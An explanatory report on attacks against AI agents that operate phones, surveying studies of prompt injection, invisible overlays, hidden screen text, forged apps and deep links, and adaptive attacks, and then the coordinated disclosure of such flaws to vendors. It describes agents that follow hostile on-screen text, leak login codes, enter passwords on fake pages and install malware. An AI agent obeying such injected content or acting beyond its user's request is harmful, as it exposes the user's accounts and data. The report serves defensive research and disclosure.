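# Reporting Security Flaws in AI Agents to Device Makers, and Design Principles for Secure Agents

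## How an AI agent operates a phone and how it can be attacked

An AI agent on a phone is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, works towards a goal the user has described in ordinary words. The program shows the model the screen and lets it take actions such as tapping, sending messages or making purchases. Because the agent works inside apps where the user is already logged in, anyone who manages to steer it can read and send things as that user. Security researchers look for ways to do this, report them privately to the companies that can fix them, and propose rules for building agents that are harder to hijack.

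Agents of this kind are on sale. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app Douyin, released its Doubao phone assistant on December 1, 2025, on the Nubia M153, a prototype handset it developed with Nubia's owner, ZTE, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). A consumer version followed in September 2026 on the nubia NaviX Ultra, with the phone-operating feature still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Google's assistant, Gemini, began operating six apps for rides, food and coffee in March 2026. By November 12, the list of permitted apps that Google sends to Android phones had grown to 114, according to Siddiqui's *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (2026). When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order food through the Indian delivery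 app Zomato, it found the dish, put it in the cart and left the payment to him.

### One message, step by step

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, reverse-engineered nine phone agents and derived one general loop from them. In their example, a user asks the agent to message John on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and tell him to be on time for the 3 pm meeting. The agent first breaks the request into smaller tasks: open WeChat, find John, write the text, and send it.

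Next, the agent has to work out what is on the screen, using a screenshot or the view tree. With a screenshot, text recognition picks out the words, another model picks out the icons, and the program matches the two by position. More advanced agents give the whole image to a model that accepts both images and text. The view tree is Android's structured list of the elements on the screen, with each element's type, position and identifier. For example, the name field on WeChat's contact card has its own identifier, so an agent can find it in the tree without a screenshot. Many agents combine the two sources, but either can differ from what a person would see. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) showed that a screenshot can contain lettering too faint for human eyes, and another app's window can add extra elements to the tree.

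The agent then chooses an action. Some agents, especially those built by phone makers, rely on fixed scripts and use the model mainly to interpret the request. Others call the model at every step. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, the program draws numbered boxes around the tappable elements on a picture of the screen and sends it to a model, along with the task and the steps so far. The model returns a short structured answer that names an action and a target, such as a tap on element 3. If the model is a remote service, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, the contents of the screen leave the phone.

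The agent can open WeChat by asking Android for the app by name, following a link to a page inside the app, or tapping its icon on the home screen. Inside the app, it simulates touches and typing. Some agents stop for the user's approval before sensitive actions, meaning those that are costly, private or hard to undo.

Afterwards the agent reads the screen again and sends the contents to the model with the original goal, so the model can check whether the message to John was sent. If it was not, the agent tries something else. The loop runs until the model reports success, an error stops it or the program reaches its step limit. Some time always passes between reading the screen and tapping it, so an agent that taps by coordinates will press whatever is at that spot when the tap arrives.

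### What access each kind of agent has

Phone agents differ considerably in how much of the phone they can access. A system-level agent comes preinstalled, with privileges from the device maker that ordinary apps cannot have. Examples are YOYO, on phones from the Chinese maker Honor, and Doubao, on the Nubia M153. Such agents can send simulated touches directly to the operating system. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, Doubao does this through an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers typically reserve for their own components. The Doubao team acknowledged that the permission is system-level and denied any malicious hacking.

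In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined Doubao's permissions and found that it can also read the image on its way to the display and run other apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software and that the user need not be looking at. They call this set of powers "God Mode". The label is a little overstated, because in their trials the agent could not take screenshots of pages that an app had marked as secure, and it refused to transfer money or delete email.

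Google's approach is narrower. Its developer guide, *Android Computer Control*, describes a framework that only preinstalled assistants with a special permission may use. The assistant requests a session with up to six apps, Android asks the user for consent, and the apps then run on a virtual display where the assistant can take screenshots, tap, swipe and type. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction. Google also maintains lists of which assistants may use the framework and which apps they may operate. Phone makers can remove apps from their list but not add any. Agents described as "system-level" can therefore have very different amounts of access.

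A third-party agent lacks the device maker's privileges. AutoGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is an ordinary Android app that relies on Android's accessibility service. This interface is meant for screen readers and similar aids, and it lets one app read and press the controls in others. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, a policy for apps on Google Play, forbids using the interface to let an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". The policy exempts only tools for people with disabilities, and a general voice assistant does not count as one.

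Research frameworks such as Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and Tencent's AppAgent run on a computer connected to the phone. They take screenshots and send taps over the Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool that the user has to switch on. No phone maker has vouched for these programs, yet the debugging link gives them wide control, and an attack that starts on the phone can spread through the link to the computer. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "third-party agent" for these computer-run programs, while Wu and colleagues use it for apps like AutoGLM. Both kinds are third-party agents if the term means agents without special access granted by the device maker.

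### Indirect prompt injection

To send John the message, the agent has to open the conversation with him, which also displays John's recent messages. Those messages are untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that did not come from its user or its maker. Web pages, notifications and other apps' screens are also untrusted content. Indirect prompt injection is text or images in untrusted content that the agent follows as if they were its user's instructions.

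David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. On a phone, the consequences can go well beyond a wrong score because the agent can act on what it reads. It also rereads the screen at every step, as *Not an A11y* (2026) points out, so hostile text has many chances to get in.

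Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the form's data, so that the database engine can never treat the data as a command. Language models lack this separation. A model receives the maker's rules, the user's request and the text from the screen as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

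Model makers label the parts of the sequence and train models to give the user's words more authority than text from a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects those labels. They trained a probe, a simple classifier of that activity, to recognise which label surrounds a piece of text. They used the same training passages under every label so that the probe could not rely on wording. Then they applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

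A probe gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average score of 85% as "own reasoning" when the labels were correct. The score was 83% with all labels removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so style outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least of this confusion and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

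A model can apparently contain usable information about which text is an instruction and still act on the wrong text. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a classifier that used a model's internal activity to tell instructions from data, even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues between training and test. It scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while a classifier that used only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

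Changing the structure of the input seems to help. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of each of two small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version was trained with the usual single sequence, and the other with separate streams for the system's rules, the user's input and the model's answer. Separate streams lowered the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the model does what the attacker wants, on nearly every benchmark, without any dedicated security training. This is decent evidence that the single stream is part of the cause, though results from two small models don't show how far the gain carries over to large ones. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels, delimiters and written warnings are worth having in the usual design but do not form a hard security boundary. A model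 of that design can often tell instructions from data, but not reliably, and an attacker can keep rephrasing until it fails.

### The two usual attackers

Most studies of phone agents assume that the attacker either developed an app on the same phone or wrote something the agent reads. *MobileProbe* (2026) covers both kinds of attacker and assumes that neither has special access to the system, can see the agent's internals or can change the user's request.

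The victim has installed the app, which looks harmless. In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the user may also have been persuaded to let it draw overlays, which are windows, sometimes invisible, that one Android app places on top of another. Zhang and colleagues assume the app runs in the background. Some of their attacks need no permissions, and others need ones that utility apps commonly get, such as access to shared storage. The app cannot take over the operating system in either study.

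Such an app can interfere with the loop in two places. It can mislead the model by putting false text or a false button on the screen, or it can intercept the tap by placing an invisible window over the real button. In the WeChat example, the second attack would let the agent read the screen correctly and choose the right send button, but its tap would land on the invisible window. Better judgement in the model would not prevent this. The user may not notice an attack, because the agent may be working on its own display. Zou and colleagues built a test app whose false notice appeared only on Doubao's virtual display.

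An attacker who uses hostile content doesn't need to install software on the phone. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) calls this situation "benign user, malicious environment". The user asks for something ordinary, and the attacker's text arrives in an SMS, a web page, a social media post or a file. This attack is easier to mount than one that requires installed software, but it consists entirely of words and pictures, so it works only if the model follows them.

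Researchers at the security firm SafeBreach carried out such an attack on Gemini, which reads incoming notifications on Android for context. eWeek's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* describes how instructions hidden in a message led the assistant to pass on the user's data. According to SC Media's *Android Gemini prompt injection flaw patched by Google*, a user who answered "yes" to an innocent question could also unknowingly approve the hidden command. SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August, and Google fixed it on its own servers in November.

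### Who may own part of a flaw

Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. The aim is to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it.

Up to four parties may each be able to fix part of a security flaw in a phone agent. The device vendor makes and maintains the phone and chooses which agent to preinstall and what privileges to give it. The operating-system maker decides which permissions exist and sets the rules for drawing over other apps. The model provider trains the model that follows or ignores injected text. The app developer builds the apps that the agent operates and can mark pages as secure or require a password before a payment.

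One company often fills several of these roles. When Gemini orders from Zomato on a Samsung Galaxy S26, Samsung is the device vendor, Google supplies both the operating system and the model, and Zomato is the app developer. According to *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026), Google is extending its agent features to other phones, including Motorola's Signature 27. Motorola is the vendor of that phone, and Google still supplies the operating system and the model. On the Nubia M153, ZTE is the vendor, ByteDance provides the assistant and the model, and the operating system is built on Google's Android.

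If a hostile message gets an agent to forward a WeChat login code to a stranger, the model has followed the message, and the device vendor has given the agent the access it needed to do so. WeChat can't reliably intervene because, as Zou and colleagues note, Android gives apps no standard way to tell an agent's taps from a person's. App developers must therefore accept all of an agent's taps or block the agent outright. WeChat and several Chinese banking apps blocked Doubao in December 2025. The consumer version of Doubao includes a protocol that lets apps declare limits on automation, and TechNode reports that Doubao has promised to respect apps that refuse it.

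With open-source research frameworks, it can be hard to find anyone to report a security flaw to. Zhang and colleagues set out to notify the projects they had tested and found that the path "was not always straightforward".

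## What security tests of phone agents have found

Wu and colleagues worked out how nine phone agents operate, then attacked all of them. Their testing tool, AgentScan, runs on a computer connected to the phone. For each attack, it sets up hostile conditions, usually with a purpose-built app, gives the agent a task and records what the agent does. Five of the agents are research frameworks: AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT, AppAgent and two versions of Mobile-Agent. The other four are commercial products, which the researchers anonymised as Agent-A to Agent-D. The frameworks all ran on GPT-4o, so differences between them should come from their design rather than the model.

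### Nine agents and eleven attack surfaces

AgentScan covers eleven attack surfaces, or points where an attacker can interfere with an agent, in three layers: the language model, the screen and the system. In the table, an agent counts as affected if the attack worked on it at least once. Three of the attacks did not apply to AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT.

| Layer | What the attacker does | Research frameworks affected | Commercial agents affected |
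|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives the agent a harmful instruction | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Language model | Adds malformed text that confuses the model | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Screen | Shows a fake button near the real one | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Screen | Installs an app with a copied name and icon | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Screen | Adds false elements to the view tree | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Screen | Displays text that the agent takes as an instruction | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
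| Screen | Places an invisible overlay on a real button | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Screen | Brings up a pop-up just before the agent taps | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| System | Forges an app's package name | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| System | Intercepts another app's deep links | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| System | Reads private data in the phone's logs | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 |

Wu and colleagues ran ten trials per agent for each attack in the language-model and screen layers. For the system layer they give only a yes or no. On average, each agent fell to 6.3 of the eleven attacks. AppAgent did worst, with eight, and Agent-A did best, with four. (The researchers give five as the lowest count in their text, but the average only works out with Agent-A at four.)

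Invisible overlays and pop-ups each succeeded on seven of the nine agents in the results table, despite the paper's statement that every agent failed against both. Agent-A withstood both attacks, Agent-B withstood the overlay and Agent-D withstood the pop-up. On the agents where an overlay or pop-up worked, it worked in all ten trials. Injected on-screen text was much less consistent, succeeding in two to ten trials on the agents it affected.

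In the attacks on the language model, none of the four commercial agents followed a harmful instruction, such as deleting every photo on the phone, while the frameworks obeyed in five to nine trials out of ten. This doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking the user to confirm. All four commercial agents have some way of asking, but AutoDroid is the only framework that does. Wu and colleagues also suspect that the commercial agents rely more on fixed rules, so they may have had no scripted way to carry out the request. The attacker in this test also instructs the agent directly, whereas elsewhere the researchers assume the attacker is a hostile app.

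The commercial agents did badly at opening the right app. They open an app by its package name, the identifier Android uses for it, or through a deep link, an address that opens a particular page inside an app. All four accepted forgeries of both. In the deep-link tests, a hostile app captured what a user was searching for on Meituan, a Chinese delivery service, and the start and end points of a journey in the navigation app Amap, which could be the user's home and workplace. Mobile-Agent and AppAgent avoided this because they look for an app's icon on the home screen, but this also led them to open apps with copied icons ten times out of ten. Neither group of agents checks who made the app. However, the package-name test gave the attacker an advantage, because the researchers had already replaced the genuine WeChat, Google Maps and Clock apps with forgeries.

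Agent-D can read the screen from images or from the view tree. When it used images, it followed injected text in eight of ten trials and pressed fake buttons in five, while false view-tree elements misled it in two. When it used the view tree, it ignored the injected text and fake buttons, but false elements misled it in nine. An agent's weaknesses evidently depend a good deal on which source it uses.

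The average of 6.3 in AgentScan gives all successful attacks the same weight, though they differ widely in severity. False view-tree elements are mostly a nuisance, making an agent stop or repeat itself. But Wu and colleagues also got AppAgent to restore a test phone to its factory settings, and they combined three attacks to make Mobile-Agent-v2 enter a bank password on a fake page. The combined attack assumed that the agent already had the password in its memory.

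### Frameworks that run on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested five research frameworks in 2026: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, MobA and Open-AutoGLM. All five operate the phone from a computer. The researchers devised seven attacks and ran each one 20 times per framework. Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all seven, and each of the others was vulnerable to six.

Four of the attacks falsify what the agent sees. The hostile app can display text too faint for people to see, put text in parts of the image that the phone's rounded corners cut off, imitate a login page, or alter a screenshot before the computer collects it. Two more attacks capture what the agent types. In the last attack, the agent passes on text that the computer runs as a command, which lets an app on the phone control the computer. That attack worked in all 20 trials on four of the five frameworks. Every framework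 typed the user's login details into a fake WeChat page in all 20 trials.

Zhang and colleagues describe these vulnerabilities as fundamental flaws of architecture. That description fits the fake login page and the hidden text, which worked on every framework. It fits less well for the attacks on the link between phone and computer, which some frameworks avoided through ordinary programming choices. MobA sends its screenshots straight to the computer without leaving a file that other apps can change. Open-AutoGLM encodes the text it types, which stops the computer from running it as a command. The weaknesses in this link probably come largely from carelessness in research code, and an agent that runs entirely on the phone would not have them.

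One of the attacks works against people as well as agents. An app with access to Android's accessibility service can record whatever either one types.

### Reading hidden text and obeying it

Any agent that works from screenshots might read the faint lettering, not just these five frameworks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six vision models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at five levels of faintness. Every model read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level, and four read it in every trial. The researchers count only the two faintest levels as invisible to people, based on earlier research on human vision. They report no test with phone users.

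The text was a harmless sentence, however, and a trial counted as a success if the model could read it. The text in the rounded corners did contain a command, but there too the researchers measured whether the agent recognised the words. Zhang and colleagues showed an agent obeying hidden text only in a demonstration with AppAgent, for which they give no success rate. A faint notice got the agent to wait, and a tampered screenshot then got it to type a command that ran on the computer. Their scores of 18 to 20 out of 20 show that models can read hidden text, but not how often models act on it.

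In *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran eight attacks on eight research agents, ten times each. They recorded whether the agent noticed the hostile content, whether it planned to follow it and whether it carried out the whole attack. They also gave each agent a comparable harmless task, to distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that are not capable of completing it.

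The gap between noticing and obeying turned out to depend on where the text appeared. In one set of trials, hostile content interrupted an agent that was writing a note:

| Where the hostile content appeared | Noticed | Planned to follow | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen ad in the middle of the task | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Banner ad | 99% | 68% | 65% |
| Web page embedded in the app | 96% | 68% | 63% |
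| Ad shown as the app opens | 100% | 33% | 31% |
| Email | 85% | 18% | 13% |
| WhatsApp message | 95% | 18% | 11% |

Du and colleagues suggest that an agent is harder to divert at the start of a task, when it is still closely following the user's instruction. They describe AutoDroid as fully resisting ads, but in their main results it follows nine out of ten. The table shows that AutoDroid ignored every banner but followed nine of the ten full-screen ads. The main results match the full-screen figures, which explains the apparent contradiction.

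Three of the eight attacks required the agent to move between apps, for instance to fetch a one-time login code from the phone's messages and send it to the attacker. Mobile-Agent-E completed 25 of its 30 trials of these attacks, while the other seven agents completed none of their 210. M3A, one of those seven, reads both screenshots and the view tree. It planned to comply in more than 20 of its 30 trials but got stuck before finishing, which will happen less often as agents improve.

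T3A, which reads only a text list of the elements on the screen, is the only agent that seems to have resisted these attacks rather than tried to carry them out and failed. It could easily reply to emails, and in all 30 trials it noticed the hostile content and never planned to follow it. But replying to emails was easier than carrying out the attack, so T3A's success at it doesn't fully show that it was capable of the attack.

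Android's warnings gave limited protection. One attack tried to get agents to download and install malware from outside the official app store, which required dismissing a warning that the file might be harmful. Mobile-Agent-E installed the malware in nine of ten trials, and AppAgent in six.

The choice of model can also produce misleading results. Du and colleagues ran M3A with four models and showed it a hostile ad ten times with each. The agent followed the ad seven or eight times with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick, and never with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also ignored helpful advice on the screen. Its perfect score was a sign of a weaker model, because it was apparently not taking on-screen text into account at all.

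### Newer models and attackers who adapt

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, with seven different models on 110 cases in an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. In 75 of the cases, a deceptive window or text message appears while the agent is working. In 24, the user's own request is harmful, and in 11, the phone already holds sensitive information that the agent could mishandle. Another language model reviews each run to determine what happened.

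To avoid rewarding incompetence, Chen and colleagues leave out the cases in which the agent failed by itself, without being deceived:

vulnerability rate = (full attack successes + partial attack successes) / (all cases − failures unrelated to the attack)

For GPT-5 this gives (6 + 6) / (110 − 37), or about 16%. The rate is 55% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, 62 of 110, so the most capable model on this test was also the least vulnerable. However, the formula excludes a third of GPT-5's cases, and it is unknown how GPT-5 would have handled those attacks if it had managed the tasks.

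Having agents deliberate more had mixed effects. When GPT-4o reviewed its own steps, its vulnerability rate fell from 55% to 49%. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasoned at length before acting completed 45 tasks instead of 55, and its vulnerability rate stayed at 40%.

Later tests are less encouraging than GPT-5's result, which might suggest that better models will solve the problem. *MobileWorldSafety*, published in August 2026, reports attack success rates between 40.4% and 66.9% for six agents on 142 tasks in real Android apps. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual kind of test understates the danger.

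Most benchmarks put a fixed hostile text in a fixed place. But agents can take different routes through the same task, and an agent that never opens the page with the text counts as safe. Jin and colleagues tested three agents, which missed the text in 12% to 23% of cases when a human expert chose where to put it. Their tool first runs the agent through the task without interference, then puts the text on a page along its route. This cut the misses to between 4% and 6%.

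The tool also rewrites the text after each failed attempt, based on how the agent reacted, with a limit of 15 live attempts per case. Across 83 cases in 12 apps, hostile texts adapted from older benchmarks worked 7% of the time on an agent that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the adaptive attacks worked 85% of the time. The success rate rose from 8% to 86% on an agent that paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with a specialised model for locating buttons, and from 35% to 85% on GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone. Without the rewriting, success on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 28.5%.

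So a vendor that tests its agent only against published attack texts can get an excellent score and learn very little. Templates from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, reused as fake dialogs, worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro in under 3% of cases. But the 85% success rate assumes an attacker who can rehearse against the same agent, knows roughly what the victim will ask it to do and gets up to 15 attempts. A single message sent to a stranger's phone would presumably succeed less often.

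Jin and colleagues also chose goals close to what the agent was already doing. A fake dialog counted as a success as soon as the agent pressed "accept", which takes little skill. This helps explain why their attacks did even better on tasks that the agent could not normally complete, while a lack of skill protected most of the agents that Du and colleagues tested.

Users may not notice such attacks. Jin and colleagues looked at attacks that aimed to steal or change data during tasks that the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent could normally finish. When these attacks succeeded, the agent still finished the user's task 68% of the time.

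### What each attacker has to control

Attack success rates cannot be ranked across these studies, because the attackers start from different positions and the researchers count different things as success.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | An installed app, possibly with permission to draw overlays | Depends on the attack: a stopped task, a wrong tap, leaked data |
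| Zhang and colleagues | An installed app, with anything from no permissions to accessibility access | The model reads the hidden text, or the attacker captures data or runs a command |
| Du and colleagues | Ads, embedded web pages, emails and messages | The agent completes every step of the attack |
| Chen and colleagues | Pop-up windows and text messages; in some cases, the user's request | A judging model finds full or partial compliance |
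| Jin and colleagues | Text in emails, messages and posts, or dialogs in a repackaged app | The agent does what the attacker wanted, or presses "accept" |

Researchers disagree about which attacker is realistic. Du and colleagues criticise earlier work, including AgentScan, for relying on fake apps and other simplified threats. Their own attacker needs no hostile app, but their most effective channel, a malicious ad, still requires the attacker to get malicious advertising code into an app or control part of an embedded web page. In their tests, Du and colleagues modified a notes app themselves. Sending the attack in a WhatsApp message requires only the victim's contact details, but this worked about one time in nine.

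Jin and colleagues exclude overlays because Android does not grant the overlay permission by default. Yet in 39 of their 83 cases, they assume that the user has installed an unofficial copy of an app, such as an ad-free version. *MIRAGE* (2026) assumes less than any of the other studies. Its attacker cannot alter the app, the agent or the operating system, and can only write ordinary user content, such as comments and profile descriptions, as any stranger with an account could.

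When an attack requires an installed app, the phone's existing defences still offer some protection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who install apps only from carefully vetted stores face less risk.

### What the tests leave unknown about products on sale

Ten trials can show that an attack works, but not that an agent is immune. Agents A, B and C followed injected on-screen text in none of their ten trials. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, 20 successes in 20 trials imply a true rate of at least 86% under the same conditions.

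The age of the tested models matters for some attacks but not others. Du and colleagues tested AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT with GPT-3.5-turbo, and the frameworks in AgentScan ran on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a better model can make deceptive content considerably less successful, at least when the attacker does not adapt. A newer model does not help against invisible overlays, where it matters more whether the agent checks the screen again before tapping.

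Laboratory tests could overstate or understate the risk on real phones. Chen and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both used emulators, and Jin and colleagues note that their 12 apps include none for finance or healthcare. The Gemini 3.1 Pro agent in their tests receives screenshots and returns actions, while Google's assistant on a phone also has a list of permitted apps and asks for the user's consent. The tests do not show how many of the attacks these limits would stop. But an attack that succeeded on a customer's phone would reach real accounts.

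Only Wu and colleagues tested commercial agents, and they published in May 2025, before the Doubao phone or Gemini's app automation went on sale. Zou and colleagues later examined Doubao but did not measure success rates across a set of attacks like AgentScan's. Wu and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors but did not name the four products. Owners of phones with these agents therefore cannot find out whether theirs is Agent-A or Agent-D, or whether an update has since fixed the flaws.

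## How a finding is reported to a device maker

Private reports to vendors, like those Wu and colleagues sent, follow a routine that the software industry developed over about three decades, and most of it also applies to phone agents. The routine works best for a flaw that appears every time, in one version of one product, and disappears when the maker corrects its code, but many agent flaws don't fit this description.

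### The steps from first contact to publication

Two international standards set out the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, when the vendor investigates and fixes the flaw. Much of the practical guidance comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, adapts the phases of ISO/IEC 30111 to what the centre has seen in practice.

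The reporter, who is often the person who found the flaw, first looks for the right recipient. Large vendors have a security response centre, a team that receives, judges and tracks reports. For a preinstalled agent, it usually makes sense to start with the device vendor's centre, though the model provider may have to fix part of the flaw.

Some companies are not ready for such a report. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes vendors too small or new to have a response team, and others that know their engineering field well but have little experience with internet security. Many newcomers react at first with denial and anger. A reporter who gets no answer can ask a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, to contact the vendor and mediate. Coordinators also help when a flaw affects several companies or when the reporter and the vendor disagree.

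The report has to give enough detail for a stranger to repeat the attack. The vendor first acknowledges the report, and its analysts then try to reproduce the flaw, check whether they already know about it and decide how urgent it is. An acknowledgement therefore doesn't show that the vendor has reproduced the flaw. After the analysts finish, developers prepare a fix or a workaround, and in CERT/CC's scheme the reporter confirms that it works. Vendors differ widely in what they accept and what they pay for.

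The two sides also agree on a publication date and keep the details secret until then. A leak becomes more likely the more parties know of the flaw and the longer they wait. If attackers are already using the flaw, that is a strong reason to publish sooner. On the agreed date, the vendor, the reporter or both publish an advisory, which by custom credits the reporter. The flaw may also get a CVE, a public identifier for a specific known vulnerability.

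A fix made on the maker's servers can reach every user at once, but a fix to the phone's own software reaches owners only when they install an update.

### The 90-day deadline

Many researchers publish the details of a flaw if the vendor has no fix after 90 days. The best-known version of this rule comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the first report to release a fix, and users then get 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details.

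| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Gets a grace period and releases a fix by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the 90-day deadline shortens to seven days, with a possible three-day grace period. The two sides can agree to publish earlier. Some vendors also face separate legal deadlines.

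The argument for a fixed deadline is that without one, a reporter has little leverage over the vendor. While the vendor delays, someone else may find the same flaw, and users can't protect themselves against one they don't know about. In support of deadlines, Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws its Project Zero team had found, 85% of them within 90 days. Of the 73 flaws the team had filed and vendors had fixed since October 1, 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days.

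These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They leave out every flaw that was still open, and when Google published them in February 2015, flaws filed after late November had not yet reached their 90-day deadline. Economics research offers better support. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues as evidence that disclosure greatly speeds up companies' patches.

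The main objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers before it helps users. Project Zero drew this criticism when it published flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's software after both companies missed the deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the team then added a 14-day grace period and stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends and public holidays. NetSec.news' *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports that vendors also complained that users had too little time to install fixes. The team added the extra 30 days in 2021.

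Fixes for phones face a further delay. Even if a chip maker finishes a fix on time, owners are not safe until their phone's maker includes it in an update. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls this wait the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, the team began a trial in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor and product are affected and when the 90 days run out, but gives no technical details. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask its supplier about the fix. Willis concedes that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors that no other companies depend on. The same gap could arise between the maker of an agent and the phone brands that preinstall it, such as ByteDance and ZTE.

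AI security companies do not all allow 90 days. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* allows 60 days, with 30 more in special circumstances. The period starts when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a report of it, so a vendor that is told later has less than 60 days.

Setting a fixed disclosure period assumes that a fix is possible. The security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the flaw remained in GPT-3 because it had no quick fix.

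A 90-day deadline for publishing seems fairer for a narrow finding than for the general finding that models follow hostile text. If an agent taps without rereading the screen or sends private data to a stranger without asking, the vendor can change that behaviour even if hostile text can still mislead the model. For the general finding, users would have no fix to install after 90 days, though attackers would learn nothing new from reading it.

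### The AgentScan disclosure

Wu and colleagues sent technical documentation, demonstrations of the attacks and suggested fixes through the vendors' official security channels, and kept in touch with their security teams. They write that they allowed enough time for fixes before publishing, but don't say how many days. By the time their paper appeared in May 2025, two device vendors had acknowledged the reports and thanked the researchers.

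The paper does not say that either vendor reproduced an attack, fixed a flaw or promised to fix one. It also doesn't say how many vendors received a report, so the two that acknowledged one may be all of them or only some. The researchers describe the feedback as positive, but that is little evidence that the phones are more secure.

Anonymising the commercial agents kept attackers from learning which phones to target while the flaws were open, but it also removed the pressure that publication normally puts on vendors. A team could name the products after a fixed period, or once the vendors confirm their fixes.

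### The disclosure to open-source projects

Zhang and colleagues had trouble finding someone to report the flaws to. They first contacted the companies behind the agent frameworks they had attacked, including Tencent and Alibaba. Both have security response centres, but the affected programs were open-source research projects, which were not clearly within what such centres usually cover. The projects' pages on GitHub, the site that hosts their code, had no dedicated channel for confidential flaw reports.

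The researchers therefore sent detailed reports to whatever project contacts they could find and to third-party reporting services. They followed a 90-day window "where feasible" but don't specify which projects this covered. In the disclosure statement of their July 2026 text, they mention no reply from a maintainer. They promise to add any progress on fixes in later versions and warn that some flaws may stay unfixed if maintainers don't respond or have abandoned their projects.

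This gap matters because companies publish such frameworks under their own names and other developers build on them. It would also be easy to close, since a maintainer can turn on private reporting in GitHub's settings and a company can state that its response centre accepts reports about its research code.

The projects can't fix some of the flaws themselves. For example, an agent can't reliably tell a genuine system dialog from an imitation, because Android gives it no trusted sign to check. Zhang and colleagues list Google among the affected parties but don't say whether they sent it a report.

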